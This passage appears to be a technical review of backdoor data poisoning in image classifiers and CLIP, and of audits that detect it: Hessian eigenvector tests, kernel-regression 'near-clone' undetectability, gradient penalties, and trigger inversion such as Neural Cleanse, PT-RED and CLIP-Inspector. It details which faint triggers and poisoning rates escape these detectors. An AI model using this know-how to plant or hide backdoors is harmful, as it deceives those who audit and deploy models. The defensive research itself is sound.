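In the theories above, the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor, however large the training set. Their attacker does not know any individual training example, but does know the size of the training set, the learning method, the strength of the penalty on weights, and upper limits on the length of clean examples and on the model's scores. The poisoned example is a random pattern with no ordinary image underneath.

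The simplest case is a linear classifier whose clean data has no component in the direction of the poisoned example. Only the penalty on weights then limits how closely training can fit that example. Let w be the importance of each example's error relative to that penalty. Training can raise the score of a poisoned example of length r to wr², up to a maximum of 1, so the classifier certainly learns it when r is greater than 1/√w. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the pattern large enough to outweigh the lowest score the model can give. For example, if clean scores never go below −3, three times the pattern is enough.

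Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned and honest classifiers in this case give exactly the same answers on all clean data. They checked this by adding a column of zeros to real data sets and poisoning only that column. On 100 test examples, the two models' scores were identical to two decimal places.

If every direction is in use, the poisoned example has to outweigh the combined influence of all the clean ones. The length that guarantees success then grows roughly as ncR, where n is the number of clean examples, R is the length of the longest one, and c is a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the random pattern. For a data set of about 2,000 emails, each described by 57 numbers, c is around 0.5, so the guarantee requires a poisoned example roughly 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. In practice, the attack on this data set worked with a poisoned example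 no longer than the longest clean one, so the theorem's condition is apparently far stricter than necessary.

A second theorem covers networks with several layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It requires very wide layers, limits on how far training moves the weights from their random starting values, and some knowledge of how sharply the output changes near the poisoned example. The network also cannot have bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer, because the proof relies on the output doubling when the input doubles. Standard image networks such as ResNet-18 do not meet these conditions.

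One experiment used a ReLU network that separated the vehicles in CIFAR-10 from the animals. One poisoned example among 50,000 clean ones was enough to make the network give every patched test image the attacker's label. But the patch was about four times as long as the longest clean image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no permitted change to a 32×32 colour image is longer than about 55, while a plain mid-grey image has a length of about 28. The patch would therefore push pixels far outside the permitted range, and a simple check of the input values would catch it. The experiment does not show that a single example can implant a faint trigger. Peinemann and colleagues also state that they did not study whether detectors would find their backdoors.

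### What an auditor can infer

A model can learn a weaker trigger in directions where clean images hardly vary, so those directions are worth auditing. An auditor could compute the principal directions of a collection of clean images, add small amounts of the least variable ones to test images, and see whether the model's answers shift towards one class. This test is an inference from the theory, and none of these papers includes it.

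Measuring which directions have little variance requires many clean images. With only 500 CIFAR-sized images, at least 2,573 of the 3,072 directions appear to have no variance, because 500 points can vary in at most 499 directions. The auditor would need more images of the same kind, or would have to limit herself to patterns she has other reasons to think are rare, such as fine chessboards.

A clean classifier can also respond strongly to a faint pattern that happens to differ slightly between two classes, so a strong response in a low-variance direction doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. In the linear theory, a clean classifier's weight along each principal direction is proportional to the difference between the classes in that direction divided by λ + τs, where s is the variance in that direction. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 1, a direction with a variance of 0.01 gets ten times as much weight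 as one with a variance of 1, for the same difference between the classes. Comparing responses across classes may help, because a backdoor that sends many classes to one target should make that target stand out.

An auditor also cannot infer the training strength from how a trigger performs at test time. Every value of h_v below the peak corresponds to two training strengths, one on each side of the peak. In the worked example with variance 0.1, training strengths of 0.41 and 10 both give an h_v of about 0.14. If she also has the training data, the poisoned examples in it could therefore be much fainter or much more conspicuous than the trigger she recovered.

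The formulas for h_v apply to linear classifiers with two classes. The ResNet-18 results suggest that the same patterns occur in deeper networks, but those experiments also used only two classes. A deep network transforms an image many times before classifying it, so a direction with little variance in the pixels may have more in the later layers, or the reverse. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues let the inputs in their theory be a network's internal features instead of pixels. Flynn and colleagues do not propose a defence or test a detector. Their results show which weak triggers a model can learn, but a trigger that is easy to learn could be easy or hard to detect, including by methods that measure the curvature of the model's output around an input.

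## When a working backdoor leaves little trace in the model's gradients

A classifier's loss on an image is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Adding a working trigger to a picture of a stop sign makes the loss jump, even if the pixels hardly change. Some audits look for this sensitivity in the derivatives of the loss. The auditor needs the model's weights and some labelled images but does not need to know the trigger.

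### The input Hessian

For a small change d to an image x, the loss L is approximately

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value. H is the input Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for pixel value i changes as pixel value j changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, H is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million entries.

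An eigenvector of H is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that pattern. Since an eigenvector has one number for every pixel value, an auditor can display it as a picture. She can average H over many images and use the iterative Lanczos algorithm to find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues without writing out the whole matrix.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, argue that a backdoor should produce one unusually large eigenvalue, with an eigenvector that resembles the trigger. Suppose the gradient is close to zero and the trigger d lies along an eigenvector. The loss can then rise only through the last term of the formula, so a trigger that raises the loss by ΔL needs an eigenvalue of

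2ΔL / ‖d‖²

If the trigger cuts the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to 0.001, the usual classification loss rises by about 6.9. A trigger with an L2 size of 0.5 then needs an eigenvalue of about 55, while one with a size of 1 needs about 14. By this argument, the fainter of two equally effective triggers should be easier to find.

The argument assumes that the loss follows the same parabola all the way from the clean image to the triggered one. Granziol and Flynn found that a parabola fitted the loss well for a linear classifier of MNIST digits. In a deep network, the loss could stay flat near the clean image and rise only when the trigger is almost complete. The Hessian at the clean image would then show little trace of the backdoor.

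Earlier work looked for backdoors in a different Hessian, the second derivatives with respect to the model's weights. In linear regression, that Hessian depends only on the training inputs, so a small change to a small share of them barely affects it. When Granziol and Flynn poisoned a linear classifier of MNIST digits, the largest eigenvalue rose only slightly for the weight Hessian but much more for the input Hessian. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports compatible evidence from a toy MNIST network, in which the weight change that installed the backdoor lay mostly in directions where the loss was nearly flat.

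For a linear classifier with squared loss, the curvature along the trigger is the square of h_v, the alignment with the trigger. The curvature therefore peaks at the same training strength as the alignment that Flynn and colleagues calculated.

### Seeing the patch in an eigenvector

In their MNIST experiment, Granziol and Flynn put a 2×2 patch in the bottom right corner of 10% of the images of digits 1 to 9 and labelled those images as 0. Accuracy on clean images was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% for an unpoisoned model. The backdoor worked on 79.8% of the images that both models otherwise classified correctly. The patch was clearly visible in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second eigenvector looked the same as the unpoisoned model's first, as if the backdoor had added a new eigenvector ahead of the existing ones.

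They also used the eigenvector to disable the trigger. When they blurred each triggered image around the ten pixels where the top eigenvector was largest, the poisoned model predicted the same class as the unpoisoned one 86.8% of the time. The blurring did not reduce accuracy on images that the poisoned model already classified correctly.

With heavy poisoning, the trigger also appeared in the top eigenvector for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. It was less distinct on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and least distinct on ImageNet. As the poisoning rate fell, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the others closed well before the backdoor stopped working. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time with 0.3% of the data poisoned, and 77% of the time with 0.1% poisoned.

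### A backdoor in kernel regression

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers an explanation for this gap, using kernel regression. This method classifies a new image by its similarity to each training example:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel k measures similarity, and training chooses the weights a. Theorists use kernel regression as a stand-in for neural networks because, under certain conditions, extremely wide networks behave like it. The exponential kernel is

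k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The kernel is 1 for identical images, 0.61 for images a distance ℓ apart, and 0.14 at twice that distance.

Suppose q poisoned examples lie at practically the same point z, all have the label 1, and outweigh everything else the model has learned near that point. Since they are interchangeable, training gives each the same weight a. In kernel regression with a penalty on large weights, this weight satisfies

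qa + ca = 1

where c is the strength of the penalty multiplied by the number of training examples. The total weight of the cluster is therefore S = q/(c + q), which approaches 1 as the attacker adds more examples.

Let x₀ be a triggered test image and r its distance from the poisoned cluster. The cluster changes the model's output at x₀ by

Δf = S × k(x₀, z)

Differentiating the exponential kernel multiplies it by r/ℓ², so the gradient of the output at x₀ has length Δf × r/ℓ².

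For the squared loss ½(f − y)², where y is the label, the input Hessian is

H = ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f

The first term has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the squared length of ∇f, and its eigenvector points along ∇f. This eigenvalue is the curvature spike that the audit looks for:

spike = R(Δf)², where R = r²/ℓ⁴

With ℓ = 1 and enough poisoned examples to make S practically 1, the numbers are:

| Distance r | Change in output Δf | R | Spike |
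|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Moving the triggered image closer to the poisoned cluster, from 0.5 to 0.1, makes the backdoor slightly more effective and the spike about 20 times smaller. The poisoned cluster creates a peak in the model's output, and near the top the output is almost at its maximum but the slope is almost zero. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime, where r is much smaller than ℓ.

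The spike also has to be larger than the curvature the model would have without a backdoor. If that background is 0.05, Δf must exceed 0.45 when r is 0.5, and 2.2 when r is 0.1. The second is impossible here because the cluster can't change the output by more than 1. In a linear model, R does not shrink towards zero in this way, which fits the clearly visible patch in the MNIST experiment.

Granziol describes near-clone attacks as "provably spectrally undetectable", but the proof covers only the first term of the Hessian. At its peak, the output curves downwards by about 1/ℓ² in every direction. If the auditor calculates the loss with the image's true label, f − y is large there, so the second term is large too. This term wouldn't reveal the trigger's pattern, because it is about the same in every direction. However, because the proof leaves this term out, it rules out only finding one outlying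 eigenvalue, not every test based on curvature.

### What this implies for faint triggers

When an additive trigger is applied to the same photograph in training and at test time, the distance r is the difference between the training strength and the test strength, not the strength itself. A glaring trigger with a strength of 10 both times has an r of 0, as does a faint one with a strength of 0.5 both times. A faint trigger with a training strength of 1 and a test strength of 0.5 has an r of 0.5. The theorem therefore does not imply that this test misses faint triggers or detects conspicuous ones.

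Real poisoned examples also come from many different photographs. Adding the same pattern to a picture of a dog and a picture of a lorry leaves the distance between their pixel values unchanged, so poisoned images do not cluster tightly in pixel space. Granziol argues that they cluster in the network's internal features instead. Networks trained until they make almost no errors tend to give all examples with the same label similar features in their last layers, and this should include the mislabelled ones.

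Measurements on CIFAR-10 partly support this. In a network whose target class was aeroplanes, the average features of the other nine classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from those of clean aeroplanes. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. Triggered images of each class were also less spread out than clean ones. Triggered images therefore move towards the target class, but the measurements don't establish that r is much smaller than ℓ, because they give distances to the average clean aeroplane rather than to the poisoned training examples, and Granziol does not estimate ℓ for the network.

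A small distance between features does not guarantee a small spike either. When the kernel compares features, R also depends on how quickly the features change as the pixels change. Suppose ℓ is 1 and the triggered image's features are 0.1 from the poisoned cluster. If a one-unit change in the pixels moves the features ten units in that direction, R is 1 instead of 0.01.

A faint trigger does make the model's output steep somewhere. If a trigger with an L2 size of 0.5 raises the output by 1, the average slope between the clean image and the triggered one is 2, so the squared gradient must be at least 4 at some point between them. This follows from basic calculus and is not part of Granziol's argument. But the output need not be steep at either image. The near-clone result concerns the triggered image, while an auditor who doesn't know the trigger usually starts from clean ones. If she suspects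 a particular trigger, she could also measure the gradient at intermediate strengths. The theorem does not cover audits that search for larger changes to an image or compare the model's confidence in different classes.

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) provide independent evidence in *Backdoor Smoothing* that a model's output can be flat around triggered images. They tested a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to each image 250 times and measured how much the model's answers varied. The answers varied less around images with a working trigger than around clean images, and the more successful the trigger, the less they varied. The triggers were visible patterns in a corner, so the experiments do not show whether the same holds for faint ones.

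An auditor could treat unusual flatness as a warning sign but not as proof of a backdoor, because Grosse and colleagues found similar flatness around some images that had been altered to fool a model with no backdoor.

### The lag on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Granziol tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using a 110-layer residual network. The main trigger was a small L-shape, which the published code draws as three fully white pixels. The experiments varied the share of poisoned images from 0.1% to 3% and kept the trigger's brightness fixed, so they show the effect of a low poisoning rate but not of a faint trigger. The code poisons a share of the images outside the target class, so 1% on CIFAR-10 is a poisoning rate of 0.9% overall.

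For each trained network, Granziol measured the attack success rate and the overlap between the top eigenvector and the trigger, defined as the squared cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 1 if they have the same pattern and averages about 0.0003 for a random pattern of this size.

On both data sets, the attack success rate rose before the overlap became noticeable, so at some poisoning levels the backdoor worked but the top eigenvector did not resemble the trigger. An auditor would probably do worse than these curves suggest, because calculating the overlap requires the true trigger. Without it, she would have to recognise a suspicious pattern by eye or notice an unusually large eigenvalue.

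The lag appeared in two versions of the experiment. In one, the poisoned images stayed the same throughout training, and the auditor had the poisoned data. In the other, the auditor had only clean images, and the code chose new images to poison on every pass through the data. At 1% poisoning over 90 passes, this would have put the trigger on about 60% of the images outside the target class at least once. The attack was slightly less successful when the set of poisoned images was fixed.

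With heavier poisoning, the overlap fell again, although the backdoor still worked. Granziol suggests that the trigger had moved to a lower-ranked eigenvector, and checked this by finding the eigenvector that overlapped most with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this was the first eigenvector at 1% poisoning (overlap 0.50), the second at 2% (0.38), and the first again at 3% (0.50). An auditor who looked only at the first eigenvector could have missed the trigger at 2%.

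The trigger may also spread across several eigenvectors, so that none of them matches it closely. Granziol and Flynn found traces of the trigger in several of the leading eigenvectors on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the data poisoned. An auditor should therefore look at more than one eigenvector.

A second trigger, a slight warp of the whole image, gave a different result. With only 0.1% poisoning, the top eigenvector showed a grid pattern, which disappeared once the backdoor no longer worked. Granziol notes anecdotally that this trigger was harder to see by eye but easier to find with the spectral test. This shows that a change people overlook can leave a clear trace in the Hessian, but it is not evidence about low-power triggers, because a warp can be a large change by L2 size.

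### Penalising input gradients

Granziol also proposes a defence for whoever trains the model. It adds a penalty to the training objective for making the loss sensitive to the pixels:

average of L + (κ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A buyer with a finished model could use this defence only by retraining the model.

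The penalty makes it harder for the model to change its answer over a short distance. It should therefore work best against faint triggers, since a trigger half as long needs twice the average slope to produce the same effect. None of the experiments tested this prediction. The penalty also makes it harder to learn real distinctions between similar images. Granziol proves that in kernel regression, a larger κ always makes the model fit its training data less closely.

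With the exponential kernel, the penalty has much the same effect as increasing the length scale ℓ. Granziol says this makes the near-clone condition harder to meet, but the formulas imply the opposite, because the condition is that r is much smaller than ℓ. At r = 0.5, increasing ℓ from 1 to 2 reduces R from 0.25 to 0.016, so a backdoor that survived the penalty would leave a smaller spike. A larger ℓ can still weaken the backdoor, because the model then treats a triggered image more like its clean original. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty made the trigger easier to see. At 1% poisoning, the best overlap was 0.94 with κ at 10,000, compared with 0.50 without the penalty.

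In linear regression, penalising the gradient is equivalent to strengthening the ordinary penalty on weights. That may not help against a backdoor, since Granziol and Flynn found that a stronger weight penalty tended to make the attack more successful when about 1% of the data was poisoned.

In the deep networks, a stronger gradient penalty reduced both attack success and accuracy. The penalty worked much better together with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The following results are for augmented training with 2% poisoning:

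| κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 passes through the data, raising the penalty strength κ from 10,000 to 100,000 almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Granziol claims that penalised and augmented networks are the first known to be immune to data poisoning. But after 450 passes with the strongest penalty, accuracy was 3.9 points higher and the backdoor worked 70.68% of the time.

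Granziol also reports that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and attack success, though the table shows a small improvement at best. The network trained for 450 passes with κ at 30,000 had about the same attack success rate as the one trained for 90 passes with κ at 10,000, and was 1.4 points more accurate. But the network trained for 450 passes with κ at 100,000 was almost identical on both measures to the one trained for 90 passes with κ at 30,000.

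## Reconstructing a possible trigger for every class

Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify clean images as a given class, and repeats the search for every class. It considers larger changes than curvature tests, which examine how the model behaves very close to an image.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), developed one of the first audits of this kind. They assume that a trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern t, as a patch or a blend does. For a candidate class c, the audit looks for the m and t that minimise

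average of L(f((1 − m)x + mt), c) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, the average runs over clean images x, and L is the classification loss with c as the correct label. The mask size ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The first term falls as more images are classified as c, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. Without the second term, the search could succeed for every class by covering the whole image with a picture of c.

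The search applies a starting mask and pattern to a batch of images, then uses the gradient of the whole expression to adjust both. It repeats this many times, raising or lowering λ so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the images are still classified as c. The auditor records the final mask size and moves on to the next class.

An opaque 4×4 patch has a mask size of 16, and so does an 8×8 patch at 25% opacity. If an attacker plants a 4×4 patch that sends nearly every image to the target class, the smallest mask that does the same can't be larger than 16. The other classes have no such limit, so their masks should be larger.

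The search time grows with the number of classes. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the classes settled after about ten steps, so they stopped early for most classes and finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious and 100 random ones. This cut the time to 1.3 hours.

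### The outlier index

To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, the audit calculates

index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The audit flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

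Suppose a model has ten classes. The nine clean classes have mask sizes of 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 67 and 70, and the target class has a mask size of 20. The median is 60.5. The distances from the median, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 40.5, so the MAD is 4.5 and the denominator is 6.67. The target's index is 40.5/6.67, or about 6.1, and the audit flags it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the target would be only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, because its extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

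If the target's mask size is 50 instead, the median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls to 10.5/6.67, or about 1.6, and the audit misses it. The target still has the smallest mask of the ten, but some class has the smallest mask in a clean model too, so the ranking alone can't show a backdoor. With these nine clean classes, the audit flags the target only if its mask is smaller than about 47.

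A faint trigger can easily fall on the wrong side of that threshold. A blend at 5% opacity over a whole 32×32 image has a mask size of 0.05 × 1,024, or about 51. That is more than three times the mask size of an opaque white 4×4 square, which is far easier to see.

The threshold also doesn't adjust for the number of classes. If mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes fall more than two standard deviations below the middle. A clean model with ten independent classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 1,283 classes would produce about 29 on average. Wang and colleagues flagged the true target and 23 other classes in their backdoored face-recognition model, but none in the clean version.

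They do not consider this a problem in practice, because the flagged classes really are easier to reach, and retraining the model to resist the reconstructed triggers lowered accuracy by less than 1%. This works for an owner who wants to repair a model, but is less helpful to a buyer who has to decide whether the seller tampered with it.

### What the search recovers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square in the corner, covering about 1% of the image. The other two, both for face recognition, came from attackers who had designed larger triggers to excite particular neurons. The index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for their clean counterparts.

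| Model | Mask size of planted trigger | Mask size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| Neuron-based square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Neuron-based watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The reconstructed triggers for the four white squares appeared in the right corner, with some pixels missing or in the wrong colour. Those for the neuron-based triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. All six reconstructions still redirected more than 97.5% of images. A reconstruction can therefore activate the backdoor without matching the attacker's trigger.

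The audit becomes less reliable when the trigger is larger than it assumes, or when there are more triggers or target classes than it assumes. On 32×32 images of traffic signs, the target's mask size fell within the range of the clean classes once the planted square was larger than 14×14 pixels. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same target, one run found only one of them, though three rounds of searching and repairing reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. When more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, the search still recovered small masks for them, but too many classes had small masks for any to be an outlier.

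### PT-RED

Xiang and colleagues designed their audit, often called PT-RED, for faint additive triggers. It searches each pair of classes separately, so it does not assume that the trigger works on every class. For a source class s and a possible target t, the search starts with a perturbation v of zero and changes it in small steps that raise the average probability of class t over the perturbed source images x + v. It stops as soon as 80% of these images are classified as t. The size d of the pair is the L2 length of v at that point. The search does not penalize size, but v tends to be small because the search starts from zero and stops early.

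A very small change to a photograph is often enough to move it across a class boundary. In a clean network, a single change that moves most of a class across should need to be much larger, because the images lie in different places relative to the boundary. If the network has a backdoor, the trigger is a small change that works on most of the source class.

The audit then converts each size to its reciprocal, r = 1/d, so that suspicious pairs have large values. With ten classes, a single target can account for at most nine of the 90 pairs. The auditor sets aside the nine largest reciprocals and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81. The fit allows for the fact that these are the smallest 81 and not a random sample. If G(r) is the resulting probability that a clean pair has a reciprocal below r, the p-value of the largest reciprocal is

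p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

The audit flags the model if p is below 0.05, which requires the most suspicious pair to be so extreme that only about one clean pair in 1,750 would match it. The exponent corrects for the number of comparisons, which the Neural Cleanse index does not do. But the formula assumes the 90 pairs are independent, which is doubtful because the nine pairs with the same target all depend on how the model recognises that class.

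*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* uses a variant that calculates one p-value per class, each time leaving that class's own pairs out of the fit. It then calculates the probability that the smallest of these p-values would be that low by chance. With ten classes, a smallest p-value of 0.005 gives a probability of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.049, which is only just significant.

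Similar classes need the separate correction mentioned earlier. If a model already classifies 5% of cats as dogs, the search from cat to dog can reach its target with a smaller change. Xiang and colleagues record how the misclassified share grows with the size of the change, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve back to where the share would be zero. They add the extra length to d, so the pair looks less suspicious.

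The method can find very faint triggers. In one set of tests, the trigger was a chessboard pattern with an L2 norm of 0.2, which changes the affected pixel values by about 1.3/255. The attacker had used it to make the networks classify cars as trucks, and the audit identified both the source and target classes in 23 of 25 networks.

### When the trigger has another form

Each audit searches only for changes of the form it assumes. Neural Cleanse searches for a mask and pattern, which change dark and bright pixels by different amounts, as the earlier example of a white blend showed. It can therefore only approximate an additive chessboard, and the approximation covers half the image.

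In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues, however, this mismatch mattered less than the number of source classes. The standard version of Neural Cleanse found the target in all 25 networks when the chessboard redirected all nine other classes, but in only 4 of 25 when it was meant to redirect one. As in the earlier tests with visible objects, the audit did worse because it assumes that every other class is a source. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately in such cases, and a test on MNIST with one source class succeeded.

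PT-RED has the opposite difficulty with patches. No fixed additive change can turn every image's corner mid-grey, because dark pixels would have to become brighter and bright pixels darker. A white patch is possible, since adding 1 to each value and clipping the result gives white on any image. But for a 4×4 colour patch, the L2 length of this change is √48, or about 6.9, about 35 times that of the chessboard. A change no larger than this may well be enough to cause misclassification between clean class pairs too.

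Xiang and colleagues found that when they planted patterns with a larger norm, a much weaker change with similar features was often enough to make the classifier assign source-class images to the target class. They also report a proof of concept in which a more general version of the audit handled patches and multiplicative changes.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a separate audit by the same research group for triggers that are visible objects. This audit fixes the area, for example squares 5, 6 and 7 pixels wide, and searches for the pattern in that area that redirects the most images, rather than fixing the success rate and searching for the smallest change. For each class pair, it averages the best success rate over the sizes, and it treats the pair with the highest average as the most suspicious.

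A warp fits neither form, but an audit could still catch it by finding another change that activates the same backdoor. This seems to have happened in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which tested four publicly available models with a warping backdoor. The Neural Cleanse index for these models was between 1.03 and 1.74, below the threshold. With the paper's own search, which also cannot represent a warp, the index was between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues explain that the models had learned simple features of warped images, such as curly lines, which a few altered pixels can imitate.

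### Changing what the search can find

Tao and colleagues remove the mask. In Neural Cleanse, the mask multiplies the pattern, so the effect of adjusting one depends on the current value of the other, and the search often gets stuck. It then leaves many faint mask values that it can't remove without losing success. Tao and colleagues give every pixel value two free numbers instead, p for brightening and n for darkening:

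x′ = x + ½(tanh(p) + 1) − ½(tanh(n) + 1)

Pixel values here lie between 0 and 1, and software clips the result to that range. The function ½(tanh(p) + 1) rises from near 0 when p is very negative to near 1 when p is large. The search can therefore leave a pixel almost unchanged by keeping both of its numbers very negative, where small adjustments to them barely affect the pixel. A penalty adds up the changes over all pixels, counting only the largest change among the three colour channels at each one.

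Neural Cleanse and the new search were both run on a clean CIFAR-10 network to find a change that makes the network classify aeroplanes as dogs. Neural Cleanse altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of the test images. The new search altered 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. Each of those 39 pixels can change by the full range, so the change is not necessarily fainter.

Other methods search for more general triggers. UNICORN (2023) learns a transformation of the image, so the trigger need not be a patch or an addition to the pixels. BTI-DBF searches in the network's internal features. DISTIL (2025) guides the search with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A more general search can match more real triggers, but it can also find more ways to redirect a clean model, so it needs other limits on what counts as suspicious.

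A 2024 study at NDSS, a computer security conference, found that gradient-based inversion depends on how sharply the model's output changes near the trigger. A faint trigger makes the output change sharply somewhere, but the search may never reach that point if the output barely changes around the clean images where the search starts.

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, uses no gradients and needs only the model's outputs and a few clean images. The auditor chooses some trigger templates, such as patches, blends, filters and warps, and the program searches within each one. To search for a patch, the program starts with a random one and repeatedly changes its shape, its position or the value of one of its pixels. It keeps any change that makes the patch work better. It may also keep a change that makes the patch work worse, with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. This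 technique, called simulated annealing, lets the search escape from a patch that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall.

The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search. With 50 images it moves in steps of 2 percentage points, so an improvement that doesn't yet change any image's predicted class doesn't affect it. DeBackdoor uses a continuous measure that registers these improvements, and Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between this measure and the attack success rate. With a different calculation of success, DeBackdoor can also search for one-to-one and all-to-all backdoors, which Neural Cleanse does not look for in its standard form.

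DeBackdoor still depends on the score rising as a candidate approaches the real trigger. If only an almost exact copy has any effect, annealing has as little to guide it as gradient-based search does. The auditor also has to limit the templates, because if a patch could cover the whole image, the program could replace every image with a picture of a dog and report a perfect trigger for the class "dog" in any accurate model.

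### CLIP-Inspector

In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) also fix the size of the change and measure how well it works. They audit versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. A company can adapt CLIP to a new task by training a small extra network that adjusts the text side, and an attacker can put a backdoor in that network without changing how CLIP represents images. The researchers argue that UNICORN and similar methods would miss such a backdoor because those methods look for abnormal activity in the image features. They did not test this, because they considered those methods incompatible with the set-up.

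For each candidate class c, their search looks for a change δ that minimises

−average of [l_c(x + δ) − largest l_k(x + δ) among the other classes k]

Here l_k is the model's score for class k. The expression in brackets is a margin, and some audits measure margins without reconstructing a trigger. The change can alter each pixel value by at most 4/255. The search takes 32 steps to make one pass through 1,000 unlabelled photographs that belong to none of the candidate classes. The audit then measures how many other unrelated photographs the model assigns to class c when the change is applied.

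A target class should combine high success with a low loss. The audit therefore converts both to standard deviations from the average class and subtracts the second from the first:

score = z_success − z_loss

The next table shows results for five models trained on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. The clean model has no target, so its first and last figures presumably refer to the class that was the target in the other models. The middle column is calculated from the differences Jindal and colleagues report.

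| Backdoor | Success for target class | Highest success for another class | Average loss for target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| Faint noise, up to 4/255 | 94.7% | 28.5% | −8.2 |
| Blend | 99.0% | 26.3% | −11.2 |
| Sparse pattern, up to 8/255 | 92.7% | 26.9% | −6.3 |
| Warp | 73.3% | 22.7% | −4.6 |

A negative loss means the target class scored higher on average than its strongest competitor. The blend the attacker planted changes some pixel values by 40/255 or more, but a change a tenth as large activated the backdoor almost every time. The search also found an additive change that activated the warping backdoor, though less reliably.

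Neural Cleanse's success rates were much less useful on the same five models. They exceeded 99% for the target class in every backdoored model, but also reached 99.6% for the corresponding class in the clean one. This follows from its design, which enlarges the mask until the model assigns nearly all images to the class being tested. The mask size was more informative, at 575 to 4,896 for the real targets and 9,875 for the corresponding class in the clean model. However, mask sizes also vary widely between classes without a backdoor, reaching about 17,350 for another class in the clean model, so a target's mask must be very small to stand out.

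CLIP-Inspector gave the right verdict on 47 of 50 models across ten data sets. Its three errors were on data sets with classes that the model itself tended to confuse, such as types of aircraft. For models with the faint-noise backdoor, the average success rate of the reconstructed trigger fell from 95% with 1,000 photographs to 89% with 500 and 60% with 100.

The audit flags a model if its highest class score is at least two standard deviations above the model's average. If the scores of 50 classes without backdoors follow a bell curve, there is a 68% chance that at least one will be that high, yet the audit wrongly flagged only one of the ten clean models. A minimum success rate for the reconstructed trigger might explain why there were so few false alarms. In a further test, on backdoors designed to evade the audit, Jindal and colleagues rejected one high score because the reconstructed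 trigger worked less than half the time. The same requirement would clear the clean Caltech101 model, where no class in the table had a success rate above 34%. An auditor who used the threshold of 2 without a minimum success rate could get far more false alarms.

### Small changes that redirect clean models

A single change that misleads a model on many different images is called a universal perturbation. Clean models have them too, and Jindal and colleagues note that trigger inversion sometimes finds one instead of a planted trigger. This is a serious problem when the trigger is weak, because the auditor has to tell one small change from another.

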